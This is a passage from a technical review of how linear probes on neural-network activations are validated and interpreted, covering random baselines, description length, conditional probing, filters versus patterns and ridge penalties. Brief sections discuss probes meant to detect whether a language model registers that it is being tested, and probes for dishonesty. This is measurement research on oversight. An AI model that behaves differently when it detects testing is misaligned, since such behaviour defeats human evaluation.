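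The untrained network in this table keeps ELMo's trained embeddings, whereas Zhang and Bowman's was random throughout. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the later layers learned, while randomising them too tests the effect of all the training. Anyone reporting a "random baseline" should specify whether its embeddings were trained.

Shuffling the labels rules out luck. The researcher assigns the real labels to the examples at random, trains and tests the probe again, and repeats this B times. If k of the B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

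p = (1 + k)/(1 + B)

The p-value from a permutation test can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 shuffles of the labels, or below 0.0099 with 100. Every shuffled run has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Suppose probes are tested on 100 balanced examples at each of 30 layers, and the labels mean nothing. The best layer would score about 60% if the layers' errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. A score of 58% at the best layer is therefore no evidence, though it would be weak evidence at a layer fixed in advance.

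Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows how high this floor can be. The probes are meant to detect whether a language model registers that it is being tested. Each uses a mean-difference direction from 204 pairs of prompts, and its score is the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 at any layer, in either direction. Noël kept this procedure but swapped the two prompts in randomly chosen pairs, so that the resulting direction could carry no information about testing. Across four Qwen2.5 models with two prompt formats each, the directions from the swapped pairs reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The smallest model's published score was 0.211. Its floor was 0.148 with one prompt format, about two standard deviations below the score, and 0.206 with the other, only slightly below it.

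### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for their number, found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that research on neural networks produces the same kind of false finding. If a method returns an explanation of what a network with random weights has learned, the method is at fault, because such a network has learned nothing.

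The paper's minimal example uses BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, with all its weights randomised. A search through the layers and principal components of its activations for 300 film-review sentences found many "significant" correlations with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. None of the correlations stayed significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also collects cases from other methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification, can look just as plausible when the weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and searches for circuits and causal structure have also produced explanations of random networks.

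As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose using the p-value formula above with random networks in place of shuffled labels. They tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

- For sentiment, they trained probes on 1,000 review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
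- For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly above the random networks, and by much less than they were above a baseline of always guessing the most common tag.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used a small language model, pythia-160m, and kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the random layers this dropped to about 38%, while the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings and ended clearly above the random ones.

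A plausible explanation for the sentiment result is that random embeddings still give each word its own vector, so a probe on the average activation can learn from its training labels that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a moderate difference. The comparison separates what the network computes from what is already present in the input, as the paper says of parts of speech.

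The random comparison has to fit the claim being tested. One option the paper lists that takes little compute is to apply a random rotation to the activations. This is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, but it can't test a linear probe with an L2 penalty, because training will find a weight vector rotated to match and the score will be exactly the same.

### The case for using the best probe

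Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a researcher should hold the probe back. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which seeing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a label T and a representation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the representation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected logistic loss, in bits, is never less than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe gives a closer limit. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, and researchers should use the most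 accurate probe they can train.

By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it contains about anything else. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they can't contain less either. The amount of information is therefore the same for every such network, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and say that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the representation.

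They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments, however, show the limits of measuring information this way. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignores context, on parts of speech in eleven languages, and chose the best of 50 non-linear probes for each estimate. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. True mutual information couldn't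 be lower for BERT than for fastText, because someone could identify the word from BERT's activation and look up its fastText vector. The probes couldn't learn to do that from about 38,000 training words, so the estimates still depended on how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call on others to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

The data-processing argument is correct, but it shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity for interpreting a network. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the readable version. Decrypting it is still useful work, and a researcher wants to know how much of this kind of work the network has done by a given layer.

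### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to extract the labels, as well as how well the probe predicts them. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label takes −log₂ p bits to send, where p is the probability the probe gave it. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.95 takes about 0.07 bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so a fair count has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

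The online code transmits the labels without sending any probe weights. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses her probe to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

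We can compare two layers on 80 examples with two classes. For each block of examples, the table gives the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label and the code length of the block's labels. For simplicity, we assume the probability is constant within a block.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | nothing | 0.5, 10 bits | 0.5, 10 bits |
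| 11–20 | 10 examples | 0.8, 3.2 bits | 0.5, 10 bits |
| 21–40 | 20 examples | 0.9, 3.0 bits | 0.6, 14.7 bits |
| 41–80 | 40 examples | 0.95, 3.0 bits | 0.95, 3.0 bits |
| Total | | 19.2 bits | 37.7 bits |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 80 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the layers. Description length in effect summarizes the whole learning curve, and layer B's is nearly twice as long because its probe needed more examples to reach the same accuracy.

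Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe with two hidden layers, using both real part-of-speech tags and Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Length, real | Length, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

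At the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take many more bits to encode. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments on parts of speech, a probe on an untrained version of ELMo's first layer was only 2.1 points less accurate than one on the trained layer (95.7% against 97.8%), but its description length was about 50% greater (294 against 192).

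A second way of measuring description length, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. It gave lengths similar to those from the first method. The probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, and those for random tags kept between 137 and 481. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes. At the embeddings, accuracy was higher on the real task than on the random one for only two of the ten sizes, whereas description length was shorter on the real task for all ten.

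This stability may not carry over to probes with few examples. Their first block was 0.1% of the data, which is 950 examples out of 950,000 labelled words but would be only one out of 1,000 labelled sentences. An unpenalised logistic probe trained on so little data separates its training examples perfectly and becomes extremely confident. When it then gives a correct label a probability of 0.001, that label adds about ten bits to the total. The total would then depend more on the regularisation penalty than on the layer. A researcher with a small data set should start with a larger block, choose the penalty using only the labels already sent, and use the same blocks for every layer.

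### Usable information and conditional probing

Another reply to Pimentel and colleagues keeps the idea of information but limits what the probe may do with the activation. Hewitt and colleagues build on a definition that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. Choose a family V of probes, for example all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any probe in V can reach, and the usable information is

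I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss without access to the activation. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

When information is measured by what a restricted family of probes can use, computation can increase it. Take the XOR of two binary properties whose four combinations are equally common. Linear probes have zero bits of usable information about the XOR before the non-linear step that makes it linearly readable, and one bit after. The mutual information is one bit at both points. The data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information, but usable information can increase between layers, so it can be used to compare them.

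Usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, however many examples it would take to find that probe, whereas description length also depends on the number of examples needed. Usable information better suits a researcher who chose linear probes because the next layer also takes weighted sums.

Hewitt and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of using the embedding baseline, which is to subtract its score from the layer's score. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech in 90% of cases, and a layer encodes the part of speech only in the other, ambiguous 10%. A probe on this layer might be 20% accurate and a probe on the embeddings 90%, so the subtraction gives −70 points, even though the layer encodes exactly the cases that require context.

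Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both vectors. One probe gets the embedding joined to the layer's activation, and the other gets the embedding joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their scores measures what the layer adds. In the example, the difference would be up to 10 points.

Conditional probing helps answer whether ELMo's first layer really represents parts of speech better than its second, a question Hewitt and Liang left open. With simple subtraction, linear probes found 0.20 bits of usable information beyond the embeddings in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer is still ahead, but half of its original lead came from information that was already in the embeddings and had faded by the second layer. In RoBERTa, a larger model with twelve layers, part-of-speech information seemed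 to decline in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that they mainly lost information the embeddings already contained. For sentiment and for the names of people and places, conditional probing didn't change the trend.

Conditional probing can underestimate what a layer adds when examples are scarce. Joining two vectors doubles the number of features, and the extra features add noise when they are real activations but not when they are the zeros used in the comparison probe. Tuning the regularization penalty separately for each probe reduces the problem.

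### Correlates and by-products

A probe can pass all of these tests and still not detect the property it was trained to find. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on true and false statements, and the true ones are also the kind of sentence that people write more often. A trained language model probably represents how likely a sentence is, and a probe that reads this will appear to detect truth. It will outperform probes trained on the embeddings or on the untrained copy, because the model learned to estimate likelihood from context. It will outperform a probe trained on shuffled labels because likelihood does correlate with truth in this dataset, and its description length may be short.

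A classifier that sees only the text can catch correlates of the label in the wording. When Noël ran this check on the examples used to score the test-awareness probes, a simple count of words separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, largely because one class consisted of multiple-choice questions. Correlates that the network computes are harder to find, because this takes new data in which they no longer correlate with the label.

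The controls also don't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Marks's probes could read the XOR from LLaMA-2-13B, but not after Marks shuffled the weights. If we compared the model with an untrained network, we would therefore count the XOR as something the model learned, even though it is probably a by-product. Only an intervention on the activations could show whether the model uses it.

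## Is the probe's weight vector the direction in which the model encodes the concept?

Usually it isn't, even when the probe is accurate and its accuracy comes from the representation. The weight vector is a filter, the direction that best predicts the concept from the activations. The pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. The two differ because the probe must also cancel other variation in the activations.

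### Filters and patterns

Suppose a probe reads two features, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is the concept, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and n is unrelated, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The best weights are (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ equals s exactly. The two weights are equal in size, although h₂ alone contains no information about s, because subtracting h₂ removes the noise from h₁.

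If s changes and n stays the same, only h₁ changes. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), at an angle of 45° to the weight vector. Adding (1, −1) to the activation has the same effect as raising s by 2 and lowering n by 1, so steering along the weight vector also changes the noise.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where h₁ measures brain activity mixed with heartbeat and h₂ measures only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The sign of a weight can mislead, and so can its size. In their second example, the two classes differ only in the first measurement, but the optimal classifier's weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative measurement gets twice the weight.

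To get from the filter to the pattern, multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, Σ. In the first example, h₁ has a variance of 2, h₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so

Σw = (2×1 + 1×(−1), 1×1 + 1×(−1)) = (1, 0)

For any single probe with centred features and score ŝ = w·h, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw) = Cov(h, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

Computing Σ is unnecessary in practice, because the vector of each feature's covariance with the probe's score has the same direction. For several probes at once, whose weight vectors are the columns of W, the formula is A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the scores.

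The formula follows from writing the activation as h = aŝ + ε and assuming that the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(h, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Each filter has exactly one such pattern. The pattern describes the probe's score, so it describes the concept only if the score isolates the concept.

For a probe with weights (1, 0), whose score is s + n, the formula gives a vector proportional to (2, 1), which wrongly suggests that the concept affects h₂. When labels are available, it is safer to use the features' covariance with the labels instead of with the score. Here, the covariance of the two features with s is (1, 0), which correctly indicates that the concept affects only h₁.

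For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the pattern is the same whether it is computed from the probe's score or from the labels. The weight vector is w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), so Σw = Cov(h, y), and with two classes this is proportional to the difference between the class means. A researcher who only wants the pattern can therefore subtract the class means instead of training a probe. The equality is not exact for penalised probes, logistic probes or SVMs. Brain-imaging researchers do apply the formula Σw to SVMs, for instance in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*.

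Subtracting one class mean from the other gives a pattern even when the probe has learned nothing useful. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking held-out accuracy before interpreting the pattern. If the concept is correlated with something else in the data, the pattern includes that too.

They tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. They then correlated the weights of three logistic classifiers, and the patterns converted from those weights, with the signal's true pattern. For the weights, the correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. For the converted patterns, it was 0.96 to 0.99. All three classifiers put large weights on channels that contained the distractor but no signal.

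Sparse weights are no easier to interpret, because a concept that affects every feature may still be readable from a few of them.

### How the fitting method changes the direction

Ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, moves from the filter to the pattern as the penalty grows. With N training examples and a penalty of λ times the squared weights added to the summed loss, the solution is

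w = (Σ + (λ/N)I)⁻¹ Cov(h, y)

where I is the identity matrix. Without a penalty this is the least-squares filter, and with a very large one it is proportional to Cov(h, y), the pattern. In the example with two features, the weights are proportional to (1 + λ/N, −1).

| λ/N | Direction of w | Angle to the pattern | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | 100% |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 27° | 97.7% |
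| 9 | (10, −1) | 6° | 86.7% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 84.1% |

The probe's accuracy falls steadily as its weight vector approaches the direction in which the model encodes the concept. Choosing the penalty by accuracy would therefore select the weight vector furthest from that direction.

Other probes behave similarly. With plenty of data, the common methods find the following directions, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means.

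| Probe | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| Mean difference | μ₊ − μ₋ |
| Least squares, no penalty | Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) |
| Ridge | (Σ + (λ/N)I)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) |
| Logistic, no penalty | the least-squares direction, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance |
| SVM, large C, separable classes | the maximum-margin direction, set by the examples nearest the boundary |
| Logistic or SVM, very strong penalty, balanced classes | μ₊ − μ₋ |

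If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ only rescales the vector, and the first four rows give the same direction. Activations rarely meet these conditions, so how much the directions differ depends on the data and the penalty.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found little difference between the logistic and mean-difference directions in most cases. Their cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The paper explains that with more overlap the logistic boundary rotates to classify better, and suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. That is a good reason to use logistic regression to detect dishonesty, but the filter-and-pattern analysis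 suggests the opposite for steering, because a rotation that improves classification can move the vector away from the direction in which honesty changes the activations.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports nearly unrelated directions. Its probes predict which side a language model will take when its instructions conflict.

| Probe | Best balanced accuracy at any layer |
| --- | --- |
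| Mean difference | 0.81 |
| Mean difference multiplied by the inverse within-class covariance | 0.97 |
| Logistic | 0.92 |

The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.02 between the plain and corrected mean differences, 0.07 between the plain mean difference and the logistic direction, and 0.30 between the corrected mean difference and the logistic direction. The three vectors are normals to three different hyperplanes, each of which separates most of the same examples. The paper describes them as normals to the same separating hyperplane, but a hyperplane has only one normal direction. The corrected mean difference was computed with almost no regularisation when inverting the covariance matrix, so sampling noise may explain part of the difference between the vectors.

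Marks and Tegmark introduced these mean-difference probes to the study of language models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using true and false statements. They reported that mean-difference directions generalised about as well as those from other probes and influenced the model's output more. This fits the idea that a pattern is better for intervening and a filter is better for classifying.

### Concept vectors in image networks

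To check which direction is closer to the true one, a researcher needs to know how the activations change when only the concept changes. This is possible with images because a program can insert the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added a timestamp to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and altered the defining body part of computer-generated birds. The difference between the network's activations with and without the change gave the true direction for each image.

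Researchers studying image networks call such a direction a concept activation vector, and usually use the weight vector of a linear SVM. Pahde and colleagues compared the SVM's vector with a pattern, which they prove is the difference between the class means when there are two classes. The pattern was closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three data sets, though the SVM separated the classes better. Scaling the features improved the SVM's vector, but the pattern was still closer.

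The comparison favors the mean difference, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still the right comparison for a claim about encoding, which concerns how the activation changes when only the concept changes, but it doesn't test which direction the network uses.

An inaccurate vector can also lead to a wrong conclusion about what a network uses. In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier whose output didn't depend on the concept. A small step along either the concept's true direction or the pattern left the output unchanged. A step along the SVM's vector changed it, because a distractor had tilted that vector, so the classifier wrongly appeared sensitive to the concept.

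They then fine-tuned networks to ignore unwanted cues, using a loss that penalised sensitivity to each vector. Before this fine-tuning, 62% of the relevance in an explanation of VGG16's predictions fell on the timestamp. Using the pattern reduced this to 26%, while using vectors from lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty), logistic, ridge and SVM classifiers reduced it only to between 54% and 60%.

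The advantage was smaller in other networks. In ResNet18, no vector reduced the timestamp's relevance from 30% by more than two points. Fine-tuning with the pattern did raise that network's accuracy on images with a timestamp from 54% to 73%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. On the X-rays, the logistic and SVM vectors gave better accuracy on the altered images than the pattern did.

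### Why an unpenalised probe favours quiet directions

A probe should cancel the noise discussed so far, but with limited data it also puts weight on directions that don't help with new examples. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that an unpenalised regression does this most in the directions where the activations vary least, and then tests whether the network responds to the resulting direction.

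They analyse the weights along the principal components of the activations. The coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each one. Let z be the coordinate along one component and f the property that the probe predicts, both centred. The probe minimises Σ(wz − f)² + λw² over the N examples, and setting the derivative to zero gives

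w = cov / (σ² + λ/N)

where cov is the sample covariance between z and f, and σ² is the variance of z.

Even a component unrelated to f has a nonzero sample covariance with f, typically of size σσ_f/√N, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and of f. Without a penalty, the probe divides this covariance by σ² and gives the component a weight of about σ_f/(σ√N), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/N, so the weight approaches zero as σ does.

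Suppose there are 8,000 examples and f has a variance of 1. One component has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with f. Another 1,000 components each have a variance of 0.01 and no true relationship with f.

| Penalty | Weight on the informative component | Typical weight on one quiet component | Length of the 1,000 quiet weights together | Angle between w and the informative component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
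| none | 0.25 | 0.11 | 3.5 | 86° |
| λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 8° |

The unpenalised weight vector is almost at right angles to the only component that predicts f. Researchers usually add a penalty to improve prediction on new data. Emneby and colleagues ask whether it also gives a direction that works better in an intervention.

### The two test beds in "Pretty Linear Liars"

The first test bed is a four-layer transformer with 64 features per layer, trained to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model moves randomly between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. The best predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are the belief state, which the probes have to predict. Emneby and colleagues used all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols and weighted each by its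 probability, so the main results involve no sampling error.

One way to test a probe is to change the activation by the smallest amount that moves the probe's reading to a chosen belief. The intervention loss is then the squared difference between the network's next prediction and the prediction that this belief implies.

In the second test bed, probes predicted a person's birth year from Llama-2-7B's layer 8 activations at the last token of the name. The 8,000 prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", and the model's output was its expected decade digit, from 0 to 9. The interchange intervention copied activation values from one person's prompt into another's, and the loss was the squared difference between the resulting expected decade and the first person's birth decade.

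DAS supplied the reference for both models. For Llama, it started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent until interchanges moved the expected decade as close as possible to the correct one. For the small transformer, it learned a plane, because three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom. DAS doesn't optimize for decoding accuracy, so a shared objective can't explain close agreement between a probe and DAS.

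The table shows the ridge probe with the lowest intervention loss among about a dozen penalty strengths. The probe loss for the DAS direction comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards.

| Test bed | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
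| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe decodes best, but intervening along its direction has almost no effect. In Llama, its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The DAS direction has the most effect but explains only 31% of the variance in birth year.

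Interchanges along the least-squares direction have so little effect partly because activations hardly differ along it. Judging from the variances, an interchange between two people typically shifts the activation by about 0.2 along the least-squares direction and 2.8 along the ridge direction. The test therefore shows that the natural variation along the least-squares direction doesn't affect the output, but a much larger shift might.

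The least-squares probe overfit in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues trained on 80% of the prompts, its loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The overfitting is unsurprising because an unpenalised fit with 6,400 examples and 4,096 features is close to the error peak.

In the small transformer, choosing between the two probes by held-out loss would have meant picking the one that failed the intervention. The least-squares probe had a loss of 0.00043 on held-out sequences, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but its direction had almost no effect on the network. Something in the quiet directions does predict the belief state on new sequences, although the network's output doesn't depend on it.

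Components that have no effect individually might have one in combination, so the researchers ran DAS again within the 100 components that the Llama least-squares probe weighted most. They found no direction with a noticeable effect, but these components hold only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight. The result was the same in the small transformer, where seven components hold over 99.9% of the squared weight.

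The ridge direction has little weight on the largest principal component in Llama, even though that component has a variance of 25,570. Ridge regression therefore does not succeed just by using the directions with the most variance.

This workshop paper studies one small transformer and one property in one language model. Its theory and experiments concern regression on continuous quantities, whereas most probes are classifiers. The theory shows why an unpenalised probe is likely to find a poor direction, but it doesn't guarantee that a penalised probe will find a good one. Interventions using the ridge probe worked only partially in Llama, where they roughly halved the loss.

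The choice of penalty is another limitation. Emneby and colleagues picked λ by intervention loss and then reported that same loss, which favours the ridge probe somewhat. Choosing among a dozen values of λ couldn't alone bring a direction in 4,096 dimensions within 26° of the one DAS found, so the agreement between the two methods is more convincing than the loss. But most researchers choose λ by validation accuracy, and the held-out losses from the small transformer suggest that this could lead them to choose too weak a penalty.

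The least-squares result for the small transformer may also be unusually extreme, because a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of that probe's squared weight. A solver that discarded nearly constant components would have excluded this one and might have found a somewhat better direction.

### What standardising does to the weight vector

When a probe is trained on standardised features, dividing each weight by that feature's standard deviation converts the weight vector back to the original activation space. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does this before comparing logistic directions.

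Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to features that barely vary. Suppose a probe gives two standardised features equal weights of 1, and their standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. The weights on the original features are then 0.1 and 10, and the direction is less than 1° away from the second feature's axis. This direction is correct for reading the concept, since a change of 0.1 in the second feature is as informative as a change of 10 in the first. But an intervention along it changes almost only the second feature.

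Standardising can also cancel the protection that a ridge penalty offers against quiet features. If the features are uncorrelated, the ridge weight on a standardised feature is (cov/σ)/(1 + λ/N), and after the division it becomes

w = cov / (σ²(1 + λ/N))

If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, a ridge penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the direction is that of unpenalised least squares for any λ. If the features are correlated, the direction can depend on λ, but a given penalty still affects it differently after standardising. A finding about λ from unscaled activations, like that of Emneby and colleagues, therefore doesn't carry over to a probe on standardised ones.

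This seems to have mattered when Jiang studied a pretrained Mamba, a recurrent language model, that had been fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing the probe's direction from the activations reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, while removing a larger subspace destroyed almost all of it. The small drop is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's direction, because the activations had no larger a component along that direction than along a random one. For most other models and tasks, the ratio between these two components was in the tens. Jiang now disregards single-direction ablations if the ratio is below three.

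To return to the original scale, a researcher has to divide each filter weight by its feature's standard deviation, σ, but multiply each pattern entry by σ. The conversions differ because measuring a feature in units ten times smaller makes its values and its pattern entry ten times larger, but its filter weight ten times smaller. Using the wrong conversion makes each entry wrong by a factor of σ².

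### Choosing an estimator

A filter with a tuned penalty is the natural choice for detecting a concept, because a detector should cancel noise. Pahde and colleagues also recommend filters for this purpose, for example in networks that first detect a set of concepts and then use them to classify the input.

The difference between the class means is a better starting point than the probe's weight vector for steering or for describing how the concept changes the activations. If the property is continuous, the covariance between the activations and the label serves the same purpose. The mean difference has no penalty to tune, and in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* it changed less between two halves of the data than the logistic direction did. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that, across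 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering with a mean difference was more reliable when the two classes were better separated along it. This separation can be measured without intervening on the model.

The mean difference has the opposite weakness to least squares. Its sampling error is largest along the directions with the most variance, because an unrelated component's covariance with the label is typically σσ_f/√N and the mean difference doesn't divide this by the component's variance. In Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 examples, the largest principal component's covariance with birth year would be about 1.8 by chance, while the covariance along the DAS direction is about 1.6. Noise in one component can therefore be as large as the signal. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain recordings, where a high-amplitude artefact that is slightly correlated with the task can dominate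 the pattern.

That may explain why an intermediate penalty worked best for Emneby and colleagues. As λ grew, the ridge direction in Llama turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. A very strong penalty gives the covariance direction, which is the pattern estimated from the data, so this pattern was a worse direction for intervening than a compromise between filter and pattern. In the small transformer, the angle to DAS didn't increase again, but the intervention loss did. A strong penalty shortens the weight vector, and because the size of the intervention there depends on the vector's length, the steps become too large.

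DAS gives the most direct answer if the researcher can say what the network should output after each interchange. It needs many runs of the network, and the direction it finds depends on the interventions used to train it. It is a useful reference for methods that need less compute, and Tigges and colleagues used it this way when they compared sentiment directions. However, DAS optimises its direction to change the output, so that direction may differ from the one along which the concept changes the activations.

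For classifiers, researchers have not yet settled whether the mean difference or a well-penalised logistic probe gives the better direction for interventions. Marks and Tegmark's results favour the mean difference, but Emneby and colleagues leave it to future work to choose a logistic penalty by its intervention effect. Until someone compares the two methods across several models, a researcher can compute both directions and report the angle between them. The choice hardly matters if the angle is small, but if it is large, the researcher should test each direction by intervention before claiming that either is how the model encodes the concept.

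## Does the direction survive new data, new prompts and confounded labels?

Two equally accurate probes can point in different directions. Either works as a detector, but a researcher who claims that a model encodes a concept along a particular direction should find nearly the same direction after collecting new examples, rewording the prompts or removing a confound from the labels.

### Refitting on part of the data

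A researcher can measure the stability of a direction by fitting the probe several times on resampled data and averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of weight vectors. A stability of 1 means every fit gave the same direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016.

Gao and colleagues refitted their probes repeatedly, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples. Tuning the penalty of the logistic probes made their directions more stable in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and data set. Mean-difference directions had higher stability, averaged over layers, than those of the tuned logistic probes, but across the whole benchmark they were about four percentage points less accurate at the best layer.

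Stability scores of this kind are inflated because the refits share most of their data. Two random subsets that each keep 80% of the examples share about 80% of their members, so their sampling errors are correlated. For a mean-difference probe, this correlation is 0.8, so the stability will be about 0.8 even if the labels are meaningless.

In the earlier example with 16 informative features out of 4,096, the mean-difference direction has a stability of 0.82 when each refit keeps 100 of 125 examples. Directions from two separate sets of 100 examples have a cosine similarity of only 0.09. Refitting a logistic probe on shuffled labels would estimate its floor, which depends on the penalty. It is simpler to compare directions fitted to two separate halves of the data.

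### Concept vectors and random example sets

Researchers studying image networks encountered this problem early, because their concept activation vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of random images. To find a direction for "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on striped images from its activations on random ones. A different random set gives a different vector, and training on two random sets also gives a vector, even though neither represents a concept.

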